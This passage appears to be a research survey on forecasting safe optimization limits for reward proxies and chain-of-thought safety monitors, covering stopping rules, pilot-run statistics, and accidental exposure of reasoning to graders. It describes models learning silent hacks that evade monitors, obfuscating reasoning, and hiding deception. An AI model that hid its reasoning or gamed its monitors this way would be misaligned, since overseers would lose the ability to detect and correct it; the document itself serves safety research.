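Independent checks can show a developer that a proxy has started to fail, but only once training is under way. To set a limit beforehand, the developer needs to forecast the turning point. The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted to reward models don't provide that forecast for a new proxy, because their coefficients must be fitted to optimization runs scored by a gold measure.

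Three papers derive a limit from other information: the angle between the proxy and the true reward, a sample of responses with known true reward, and the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. All three concern reward proxies rather than safety monitors, and none tests its limit by training a language model with reinforcement learning.

### A known angle between proxy and true reward

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues study tasks with a finite number of states and actions. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension for each state-action pair. The points for all possible policies fill a shape with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never choose at random.

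A policy's expected reward is the sum of its frequencies multiplied by the reward for each action. A reward function therefore amounts to a direction in this space, and policies further along that direction earn more. The proxy and the true reward are two such directions, and the angle between them measures how much they disagree. At 0° they rank all policies identically, and at 180° they rank them in opposite order. (Before measuring the angle, the researchers remove the part of each reward that no policy can affect, such as a constant added to every action.)

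Suppose training starts in the middle of the shape and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. At first this is the proxy's direction, so the true reward also rises as long as the angle between its direction and the proxy's is below 90°. Eventually the path reaches a face, because a policy can't take an action with a frequency below zero. It then follows the face in whichever permitted direction is closest to the proxy's. Each new face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, and the true reward can start to fall at any of these turns.

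For example, suppose the true reward lies 30° from the proxy, and the first face forces the path to continue at 70° to the proxy. The proxy still rises, at cos 70°, or 34%, of its earlier rate. If the true reward lies on the far side of the proxy, it is now 100° from the direction of travel, so it falls. If it lies on the near side, it is only 40° away and keeps rising almost as fast as before. A developer who knows only the 30° can't tell which case applies, because the proxy score rises at the same rate in both.

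The stopping rule assumes the worse case. If the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ, some possible true reward falls as soon as the path's angle to the proxy exceeds 90° − θ. In terms of quantities a developer could measure, training should stop at the first policy i for which

$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1}) - J(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R \rVert.$$

Here J is the expected proxy reward, η is the list of frequencies, and R is the proxy reward after the removal of the part that no policy affects. The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance. In the middle of the shape it equals the length of R, so the developer stops when the rate of improvement falls below a fraction sin θ of its starting value. That fraction is 17% for an angle of 10°, half for 30° and 87% for 60°. (The paper's pseudocode prints the inequality the wrong way round.)

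Karwowski and colleagues prove that no true reward within θ of the proxy falls before this point. They also prove that if the rate of improvement never increases along the path, no other stopping point has a better worst case. Steepest ascent has this property, and they expect ordinary training algorithms to have it approximately.

They tested the rule on about 30,000 combinations of environment, proxy and method in small simulated worlds. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented every such fall, but it had a considerable drawback. The ranges in the table cover two ways of controlling optimization pressure.

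| Environment | Mean true reward lost by stopping | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Random transitions between states | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Grids | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Grids with a preferred path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Grids with a cliff edge | 44% | 42–44% |

Stopping early couldn't help in the four fifths of cases where the true reward would never have fallen. Even at a dangerous turn, continuing would lower only a few of the rewards that the angle allows, and most would keep rising. Losses were generally smaller when θ was small. The researchers recommend the method mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

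The guarantee also depends on choosing θ correctly. If θ is too large, the developer merely stops too soon, but if it is too small, the true reward can fall as far as it would have without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from how the proxy was trained, or by comparing the proxy with an expensive but trusted evaluation such as expert judgement.

That comparison is hard to make for a language model. If we treat a whole response to one prompt as a single action, the cosine of the angle is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward across all possible responses, with each response counted equally. A developer who samples from the starting policy measures a different correlation, dominated by the responses that policy tends to give. The proxy and the true reward could agree closely on ordinary responses but hardly at all on strange ones that the model might learn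 to give during training. The distance in the rule is also hard to measure, because the list of frequencies has an entry for every possible response. The researchers suggest approximating it from samples, but acknowledge that this may take a lot of computation and give noisy estimates.

### When there is only one turning point

Khalaf and colleagues prove a theorem that uses each response's rank by proxy score, u, instead of angles. As before, u runs from 0 for the worst response to 1 for the best. The theorem covers selection methods in which stronger selection multiplies each response's probability by a factor that increases with its rank. Best-of-n satisfies this condition. For example, going from 10 draws to 20 doubles the probability density at the top of the ranking and cuts it to about 0.2% of its former value at the median.

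According to the theorem, the average true reward then either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once, so only the four shapes described earlier, such as a rise followed by a fall, are possible. If the theorem applies, a developer who finds a peak knows that stronger selection will never reach a higher one.

The paper states this for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose a response has a true reward of 1 if its proxy rank is between 0.5 and 0.8 or between 0.99 and 0.9999, and 0 otherwise. Under best-of-n, the average true reward is 0.31 for a single draw and rises to 0.42 at n = 3. It then drops to 0.17 at n = 15, climbs to 0.94 at n = 500 and falls to 0.37 at n = 10,000. That is three turning points. For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if the true reward has at most one peak or one trough along the proxy ranking. A developer would have to check this,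 which is hardest at the top of the ranking because few samples land there.

### The share of exploits

A simple case shows what determines the location of the turning point. Suppose proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The true reward equals the proxy score, except that the top share ε of responses are exploits with a true reward of zero. The best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), so its average true reward is

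$$\int_0^{1-\varepsilon} u \cdot n u^{n-1}\,du = \frac{n}{n+1}(1-\varepsilon)^{n+1}.$$

The first factor grows with n because the best of more draws has a higher score. The second shrinks because more draws are more likely to include an exploit. Going from n − 1 draws to n multiplies the average by

$$\frac{n^2}{n^2-1}(1-\varepsilon),$$

which is at least 1 as long as n is no greater than 1/√ε. The true reward therefore peaks at the largest whole number that doesn't exceed 1/√ε. When 1/√ε is itself a whole number, that n ties with the one before it.

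| Share of exploits | Best n | KL at that n (nats) | True reward at that n | True reward at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 10 (tied with 9) | 1.40 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| 0.01% | 100 (tied with 99) | 3.62 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 0.0001% | 1,000 (tied with 999) | 5.91 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

Making exploits a hundred times rarer allows ten times as many draws, which adds only a little over 2 nats when n is large. The safe number of draws ranges from 3 to 1,000 depending entirely on ε, which can't be estimated from the proxy scores because they look the same in every row.

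Underestimating ε also lowers the true reward much more than overestimating it does. If the developer assumes 0.01% and the true share is 1%, best-of-100 gives a true reward of 0.36, less than the 0.49 from a single random response. If the developer assumes 1% and the true share is 0.01%, best-of-10 gives 0.91 instead of the 0.98 that best-of-100 would have given.

Khalaf and colleagues' shortcut for telling the four shapes apart also fails on this example. The shortcut uses the slope of the true reward at the two ends of the ranking. A positive slope at the bottom and a negative slope at the top indicate a rise followed by a fall, while steady improvement is indicated if neither slope is negative. In the example, the true reward rises at the bottom and is flat at the top, because every exploit is worth zero. The shortcut would therefore indicate steady improvement, although the true reward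 eventually falls almost to zero.

### Calibrating on known cases

HedgeTune, the algorithm that Khalaf and colleagues propose, replaces assumptions about exploits with data. The developer collects responses from the starting model and obtains both a proxy score and a true reward for each. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to ranks and then finds the strength of selection at which the average true reward stops changing. For best-of-n, this means solving

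$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0,$$

where r(u) is the true reward at rank u. The factor 1 + n ln u is positive above rank e^(−1/n) and negative below it. At n = 10 the boundary is 0.905, so slightly stronger selection moves probability from roughly the bottom 90% of responses to the top 10%. At the turning point, the true reward gained at the top exactly offsets the loss below. With 1% exploits, the equation gives n = 9.5, midway between the two tied values.

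The calibration sample has to contain the exploits. If 1% of responses are exploits, a random sample of 300 has a 5% chance of including none. The proxy and the true reward would then agree on every response, and a developer following the calibration would apply as much selection as their budget allowed. If only 0.01% of responses are exploits, the sample needs about 30,000 labelled responses to reduce the chance of missing them all to 5%.

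In this example, a developer could do much better by labelling only high-scoring responses. Suppose they score 10,000 responses with the proxy and have reviewers check the top 100. If 1% of the model's responses are exploits, nearly all of the top 100 will be exploits, but if 0.01% are, only about one will be. This works because the exploits all rank at the top and best-of-n can only return responses that the starting model already produces.

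Khalaf and colleagues first tested their approach on 60,000 responses to a single prompt. They set the true reward equal to the proxy except among the top-scoring responses, where they reversed the relationship. When the reversal affected the top 5% of responses, the tuned, softened version of best-of-n gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n at around 50 draws and above.

They then used small trained proxies, with a larger reward model as the gold measure. In some runs the gold reward rose and then fell, and tuning found the peak. In others the proxy disagreed with the gold measure from the start, and the best choice was not to select. They had gold scores for about 10 million responses, far more than human reviewers could provide. They suggest using a stronger language model or a more expensive reward model for the one-time calibration. The resulting limit is only as reliable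 as that model's scores for the highest-scoring responses, where errors matter most.

A calibration for best-of-n doesn't directly give a limit for reinforcement learning, but one for Best-of-Poisson comes closer. This method samples one response plus a Poisson-distributed number of extra ones, then keeps the highest-scoring response. When proxy scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence from the starting model is within 0.007 nats of the minimum possible for the same average score. Ideal training with a KL penalty would reach that minimum, so in principle a developer could use samples from the starting model to trace how the true reward would change under such training.

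In practice, sampling covers only a limited range of KL, because reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 draws per prompt on average, and each further nat multiplies that by 2.7. Real training also doesn't follow the ideal path, so a turning point found by sampling may occur at a different KL in training, or with different responses.

### A budget based on the amount of preference data

A developer knows how many comparisons were used to train a reward model, and a reward model trained on more comparisons should withstand more optimization. Aouad and colleagues ask how a KL budget K should grow with the number of comparisons M.

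The simplified model has a large collection of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with spread σ. Each response is a suitable candidate for a given prompt with probability p, independently of its reward. This p measures how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. If p is 100%, everything the proxy has learned is relevant to every prompt, but at 1% only about one in a hundred of the compared responses is a candidate for any given prompt.

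They prove that the average gain in gold reward over the starting policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof derives a separate limit from each of the two quantities.

K limits the gain to the ceiling mentioned earlier, √2 standard deviations per unit of √K. The starting policy chooses without regard to gold rewards, so its average gain is zero. For any positive t, a standard inequality then limits the gain after a move of K nats to K/t + tσ²/2. Choosing t to minimize this bound gives σ√(2K).

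The limit from M depends on how many responses the comparisons can cover. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are candidates for a new prompt. The policy has no information about the prompt's other candidates, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the highest-reward candidate among those covered by the comparisons. The expected maximum of m draws from a normal distribution is at most σ√(2 ln m) above the mean, and allowing for prompts with no covered candidates gives the 1 + 2pM in the formula.

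Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), a larger budget no longer raises the ceiling, so Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow like log(pM). Collecting ten times as many comparisons adds only ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, to the useful budget, and collecting 500 times as many adds about 6.2 nats.

The developer also needs to know p to calculate an actual budget from the formula. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit is 13.3 nats if p is 1, 8.7 nats if p is 1%, and 4.1 nats if p is 0.01%. The researchers treat p as a stylized quantity and don't estimate it.

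The proof that the ceiling is nearly attainable leaves further uncertainty. It uses the comparisons to rank a small set of responses completely, which takes about m²/2 comparisons for m responses, so 300,000 comparisons cover about 775 responses. If p is 1%, only about 8 of them are candidates for a new prompt, which supports a budget of about 2.0 nats. For these values, the theory therefore places the point at which the data run out somewhere between 2.0 and 8.7 nats. That range is very wide for a developer choosing a KL budget, even though the upper and lower limits on the gain come within a factor of √2 of each other with enough data.

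The researchers trained proxies of three sizes on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by their 70-billion-parameter gold model. For each proxy, they found the highest average gold reward that best-of-n could reach. They also reweighted the same responses the way ideal training with a KL penalty would.

A curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 97–99% of the variation in this peak gain when the preferences always matched the gold rewards, and about 95–96% when noise flipped about a third of the labels. Growth proportional to M or √M fitted much worse. A curve based on log M without the square root fitted nearly as well. For the smallest proxy, it explained 99.0% of the variation, against 99.2% with the square root, and it fitted slightly better when labels were noisy. Returns clearly diminish fast, but the exact formula is less certain. The result doesn't seem to rely on normally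 distributed rewards, since the gold scores were visibly skewed on the four prompts the researchers examined.

These fits describe how high the peak is, but a developer setting a limit needs to know where it occurs. Aouad and colleagues don't fit the n or the KL at which each proxy peaked, so their rule for choosing K remains a theoretical prediction. The theorem also gives an upper bound on the gain but doesn't predict a decline past the budget. A developer who exceeds the budget might only waste compute or might do serious harm, depending on how the proxy scores responses about which it has little information.

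### What each method must know in advance

| Method | Needed before training | Limit it gives | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle rule (Karwowski and colleagues) | An upper bound on the angle between proxy and true reward | The last policy before any reward within that angle could fall | The bound is too small, so the guarantee no longer holds |
| HedgeTune (Khalaf and colleagues) | True rewards for a sample of the starting model's responses | The strength of selection with the highest average true reward | The sample misses rare exploits |
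| Data-based budget (Aouad and colleagues) | The number of comparisons and how well they carry over between prompts | A KL budget beyond which the ceiling on gains stops rising | The estimate of p is too high, or the proxy fails before the data run out |

The angle rule also needs measurements of the policy during training. The developer can fix θ in advance but can't know when training will stop, because that depends on the path training takes. The other two methods give a number of draws or a KL budget before optimization starts.

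These methods depend heavily on information about rare errors, as the example with exploits shows. Suppose all responses are equally likely at the start. If 1% of them are exploits, the angle between proxy and true reward is about 20°. A developer who knew this and followed the angle rule would stop at an average true reward of 0.80. The best point on the same path gives 0.84, so the developer gives up little for the guarantee. But if only 0.01% are exploits, the angle is about 2° and the correlation between the two scores is 0.9994. This proxy would look excellent on almost any test, yet optimizing it fully still drives the true reward to zero. To distinguish it from a perfect proxy, the developer would need to estimate the angle very precisely, which again requires finding the exploits.

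A KL budget doesn't remove the need for this information, because a policy's distance from its starting point doesn't determine how much it exploits the proxy's errors. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives an example with three equally likely outputs that are all worthless, although the proxy scores the second one 1 and the others 0. Changing the probabilities to 70%, 15% and 15% moves the policy 0.28 nats and lowers the average proxy score from 0.33 to 0.15. Changing them to 33%, 40% and 27% instead raises the average to 0.40, even though the policy moves only 0.013 nats, about twenty times less.

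The same paper compares two faulty proxies on five possible outputs, with the same starting probabilities and true rewards. The first proxy overrates two rare outputs, and best-of-n raises the true reward from 0.31 to a peak of 0.68 at n = 8 before it falls towards 0.10. The second overrates the most common output, and the true reward falls from the second draw onwards. So no limit based only on the starting model would suit both. The worst-case KL bound holds for any proxy, given the starting rate of missed harm, but it allows hardly any training.

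Karwowski and colleagues outline a way to update the proxy and the angle bound during training instead of fixing both in advance. The developer trains until the angle rule requires a stop, then runs a more expensive evaluation of the true reward to get a better proxy and a smaller bound on the angle. Training then continues until the next stop. They prove that this eventually reaches the best policy for the true reward, provided that further evaluations can bring the angle as close to zero as necessary. They report no experiments with this procedure, and each new bound would have to cover the responses that the policy has just learned to produce.

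## Whether a safe limit for a monitor can be set in advance

A developer could calculate a safe limit for a monitor before training if four claims held:

1. A monitor is an imperfect proxy, as a reward model is.
2. The losses from optimizing an imperfect proxy follow regular curves.
3. A developer can fit the curve for a given monitor in small runs, or early in a large one.
4. The fitted curve holds for the full run.

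The developer would then find the pressure at which the monitor starts to fail and stop training before reaching it. In 2025, Baker and colleagues described how much pressure leads to obfuscated reasoning as a critical area for future research. The first claim is almost certainly true, and the last is the most doubtful.

### A monitor shares the reward with the task

Even good monitors miss some misbehaviour, and like reward models, they are less reliable on responses unlike the ones their builders had in mind. But in Gao and colleagues' reward-model experiments, the proxy was the whole objective. A safety monitor's score is usually combined with a task score, which may reward the misbehaviour the monitor penalizes. The safe limit then depends on the tasks as well as the monitor.

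The invented example of open and silent hacks shows how much the tasks can matter. Suppose the starting policy produces s silent hacks for every honest response, and an honest response earns a fraction q of the reward that a silent hack earns. Silent hacks become as common as honest responses after

$$t = \frac{\ln(1/s)}{\ln(1/q)}$$

rounds of training. In that example s is 1/180. When honest attempts pass the tests 30% of the time, q is 0.294 (the monitor also flags 2% of honest attempts by mistake), and t is 4.2 rounds. When they pass 90% of the time, t is 41 rounds. The monitor and its blind spot are the same in both cases, but one limit is ten times the other. Making silent hacks ten times rarer would extend either limit by only 44%.

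A developer can respond by setting a limit for only one combination of monitor, task set, penalty weight, training algorithm and starting model. This is reasonable, and the lie-detector experiments suggest it is necessary, since the same detector held up under DPO and failed under GRPO. But such a limit would soon be out of date, because developers repair faulty tasks during training, as OpenAI's team did, and each repair changes the rewards for honest work and cheating.

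### Regular curves and single runs

The best evidence for regular curves comes from Gao and colleagues, who chose a formula using data up to 6 nats and then used it to predict gold scores at 10. Other groups have since found the same rise and fall with different models. However, these curves describe averages, and a developer needs to know about one particular run. In Zhou and Tao's experiment, changing only the random seed produced very different hacking rates.

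Pilot runs can provide a limit that allows for this variation without assuming any formula. Suppose a developer carries out k pilot runs that differ only in their seeds, records the pressure at which the monitor failed in each, and takes the lowest value as the limit. If the full run is simply one more run of the same kind, each of the k + 1 runs is equally likely to fail first. The probability that the full run fails before the limit is therefore

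$$\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

If a developer sets the limit at the lowest optimization pressure that broke the monitor in three pilot runs, a common number in this research, there is a 25% risk that the monitor will break before that point in the next run. Reducing the risk to 5% takes 19 pilot runs, and 1% takes 99. The developer can reduce it further by setting the limit well below the lowest failure, but can't tell from a handful of runs how much a given margin helps. Ninety-nine runs may be affordable for a small model on a narrow task, but no developer is going to train a frontier model that many times to find out when its monitor fails.

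### Fitting the curve

If a developer can't afford many complete runs, they could try to fit the curve early in the run they care about. Take the earlier best-of-n example, where the gold score is d(1 − 0.25d) and peaks at 4 nats. The developer measures it at d = 0.5 and d = 1 (0.25 and 1 nat), and each measurement may be off by ±0.02. Depending on the errors, the fitted peak could be anywhere from 2.2 to 12 nats.

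A wide safety margin works well here because the curve is flat near its peak. A developer who stops at 2.2 nats, the lowest estimate, still gets 93% of the best possible gold score. A monitor may fail more abruptly. In OpenAI's coding experiment, the rate of cheating that the monitor did not flag began to rise quickly about a quarter of the way through training.

The larger problem is that fitting any curve requires a gold measure. Baker and colleagues write that the ground truth for evaluating a monitor is hard to obtain because hacks are hard to catch and label. A text search was enough to find the two widespread hacks in their frontier run, but each hack that worked only on particular problems, such as copying a reference solution left in the files by mistake, would need its own check.

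A developer with an easy and reliable test for some misbehaviour could put the test in the reward and would hardly need the monitor. Monitors matter most for misbehaviour that has no such test, such as deception and sabotage, so the curve is hardest to fit for the kinds of misbehaviour where a limit would be most useful.

There are two partial answers. Applying an expensive gold measure to only a sample may be enough if the misbehaviour is common enough to appear in it. Otherwise, the developer can run pilots on tasks where the truth is known, such as coding tasks with withheld tests, and use the resulting limit for the real task. This assumes that a policy learns to evade a monitor about as quickly on the real task as on the pilot. The lie detector that caught instructed lies but missed most spontaneous ones is a reason to doubt that assumption.

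### From pilot runs to the full run

Two points support carrying a limit over to a larger run. Gao and colleagues' two policies, one five times the size of the other, reached their highest gold scores at nearly the same KL divergence. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks that training against the chain of thought mostly changes what a model tends to write when it doesn't need to write its reasoning down, and does little to improve its ability to do hard thinking without writing. If he is right, monitors should hold up better against misbehaviour that requires a lot of reasoning.

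More capable models need to write down less of their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well a model reasons without a chain of thought and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. Models that predict text better before any further training also reason better without a chain of thought, and some changes in architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale.

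Eight months earlier, the evidence had suggested that reinforcement learning reduces a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI had found that this control rose somewhat with model size but fell quickly with more post-training and with longer thinking. Both results may be correct for the models concerned, but a developer who relied on the earlier trend would not have expected GPT-6 Astra's increase in control.

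A stronger policy may also find evasions that did not appear in any pilot run. Baker and colleagues observed anecdotally that their models discovered more complex and less detectable hacks as they scaled up reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues' warning that their curves could break down under active manipulation also applies here.

If the developer renewed the monitor often, each curve would only have to predict how one version holds up until the next replaces it. But fitting a new version requires labelled examples of what the current policy does. When Hollinsworth and colleagues refitted their lie detector using the old examples, it barely helped. Frequent renewal therefore requires a gold measure throughout training, and the developer would set a schedule of checks in advance instead of an amount of pressure. Nanda is also concerned that frequent refitting could leave activations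 that no probe can easily read.

### Accidental exposure as a test case

OpenAI had to use reasoning much like this after it discovered that some of its graders, language models whose scores feed into the reward, had been reading chains of thought. It needed to show that the resulting pressure was too weak to have done damage. Redwood Research's review describes three kinds of evidence:

- Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards that the graders gave.
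- The monitorability score developed by Guan and colleagues stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but did not repeat that of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- In separate experiments, various amounts of training with exposed reasoning failed to change several properties of the chain of thought. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models.

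The reviewer found this fairly convincing. He estimated that it removed 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models. He thought there was perhaps a 3% chance that the exposure had suppressed mentions of misaligned goals or other worrying content.

The reviewer also doubts that results from small experiments carry over to a full run. Graders that never see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time just because their prompts differ, so OpenAI's comparison could miss an effect on 1% of scores. He guesses that the whole run might have used ten trillion tokens. If 1.5% of those were exposed and the exposure changed the score for 1% of them, about 1.5 billion tokens would have carried some pressure. That could easily be more reinforcement learning than in almost any published study of how quickly such training damages monitorability.

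He also suggests a measurement that could serve as a unit of pressure. The developer scores the same responses with and without the reasoning visible, then divides the average difference by the standard deviation of the reward. If the result is 1/10,000, he estimates that N episodes change the chain of thought about as much as N/10,000 episodes in which the reasoning determines the whole reward. Ten million episodes with the reasoning visible would then count as 1,000 of those episodes, which the developer could compare with the number it took to cause obfuscation in a pilot run.

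This conversion assumes that the effects add up linearly. The reviewer expects this to hold for simple training algorithms with small steps, and knows of no strong evidence against it. The conversion also has to be calibrated separately for each property of the reasoning. OpenAI's experiments covered properties such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but rare mentions of a misaligned goal might disappear at a very different rate.

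Anthropic's exposures show that a developer may not even know how much pressure it has applied. Redwood Research counts three incidents. For Claude Opus 4, the company seems to have been unclear about whether to avoid training on the reasoning. A technical error then exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training, and a separate error caused the 8% exposure in Claude Mythos. According to a passage quoted by one commenter, the larger error occurred in computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering tasks, so exposure within those areas could have been far above 8%.

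Redwood Research argues that inspecting 100 random grader inputs would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8% of inputs expose the chain of thought, a sample of 100 has a 99.98% chance of including at least one of them, but at 0.01% the chance is only about 1%. A developer can look for rarer errors automatically by altering only the reasoning in a response and checking whether the reward changes. Redwood Research estimates that building a reasonably reliable process would take a couple of person-weeks. It adds that Anthropic did not rely much on readable reasoning in its risk report, so keeping the reasoning readable was not a top priority.

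### Paying the monitorability tax

If nobody knows the limit, a developer can keep monitors of the reasoning out of the reward and accept the drawbacks, which Baker and colleagues call a monitorability tax. This could mean releasing a slightly less capable model or paying more to run it. They identify three reasons a developer might be tempted to avoid the tax: training against a monitor can make a model look better aligned, shorter reasoning is cheaper, and users like to see the reasoning, which then has to comply with usage policies. Having a second model write summaries for users removes the third reason, but the first two have no such easy fix.

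How large a tax a developer should accept depends on how much harm missed misbehaviour does. In the earlier invented example, where a missed cheat leads to an hour of debugging, the developer should accept a tax of up to about 10 minutes per response to avoid the extra losses from training against the monitor. Mowshowitz makes a similar argument about reliability in general. He thinks most important AI tasks would be worth several times their current price if they were 10% more reliable, so accepting the tax is often in the developer's own interest. But he expects developers to accept too small a tax, because some of the benefit goes to everyone else.

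OpenAI gives a further reason not to penalize a model's reasoning during reinforcement learning. If nothing the model writes there lowers its reward, training gives it no reason to hide a plan.

Mowshowitz thinks that any use of a monitor's findings that affects any model adds to the pressure on the monitor, including fixing the bugs it reveals. But the amount of pressure can differ enormously between uses. Choosing the best of 20 checkpoints conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information about the monitor. If the monitor's flags enter the reward and it flags 2% of responses, a million episodes can convey up to about 140,000 bits. These are upper limits, and even a few bits can matter if they concern something important, such as which eight of ten exploitable bugs to repair.

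Avoiding direct pressure on a model's reasoning doesn't guarantee that the reasoning stays informative. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, quoted by Mowshowitz, points out that a deceptive model that is capable enough could still choose not to reveal its deception. Training on outputs can also affect the reasoning. Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's mainly because Anthropic's models don't sharply separate reasoning from output, so training on either affects the other. He doesn't think the accidental exposures were the main cause.

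### Allowing limited pressure

The same coding experiment provides evidence both for and against putting some optimization pressure on a monitor. Banning that pressure completely gives up the gain in honest solutions that OpenAI saw early in training.

Whether the gain is worth the risk depends on the odds. Let g be the benefit of training against the monitor if it holds, L the loss if it breaks, and p the probability that it breaks. Training against it is worthwhile on average only if

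$$p < \frac{g}{g+L}.$$

If the loss is 19 times the gain, p must be below 5%. Under the pilot-run rule, showing this takes at least 20 pilot runs, even if the full run behaves exactly like the pilots. Limited pressure is therefore easiest to justify for a narrow task with an independent check that is easy to run, where the developer can run enough pilots and notice a failure. Cundy and Gleave's conditions, including recall above 90% and a policy kept close to a trusted model, should lower p, but nobody has shown by how much for a frontier model.

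*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, is less absolute than Mowshowitz. Its endorsers include Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever. It warns that monitorability may be fragile and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it. This would allow developers to give up some monitorability for other benefits, but without a measured limit they have little basis for deciding how much.

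### What developers do now

OpenAI's current guidelines allow optimization pressure on a model's actions but try to keep it off the reasoning. They advise developers to tune graders to penalize attempts to hack the training environment, while preventing automated graders from seeing the chain of thought, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026). This puts pressure on whatever detects hacking in the actions and leaves the reasoning available as a separate check. That check is worth protecting because OpenAI's 2025 monitor missed far more hacks when it couldn't read the reasoning.

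The guidelines also call for thresholds that block further progress if a model too often recognizes that it is being tested, and for live monitoring that can pause a run automatically. These limits apply to what a developer observes, so they don't require a forecast of how much optimization pressure the monitor can withstand, but the measurements must stay reliable as the model changes.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that standard an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. This is also the main obstacle to carrying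 a limit over from smaller runs to larger ones.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and was evaluating monitorability during training and before deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During training, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies more on monitoring and on sandboxes, isolated environments that restrict what the model can reach. A monitor's failure does less harm when a sandbox is also in place.

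Outsiders still have few ways to check any of this. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers publish standardized monitorability evaluations. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators, covering how natural and faithful the reasoning is, how well monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much monitors benefit from seeing the reasoning. Its audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all four.

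Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), reports that OpenAI has also agreed to let a six-person team from Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, work inside the company for four months with access to training checkpoints and records of training interventions. Two of the claims the team will assess are that training did not incentivize subversion and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. Apollo plans to publish its conclusions, including the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.
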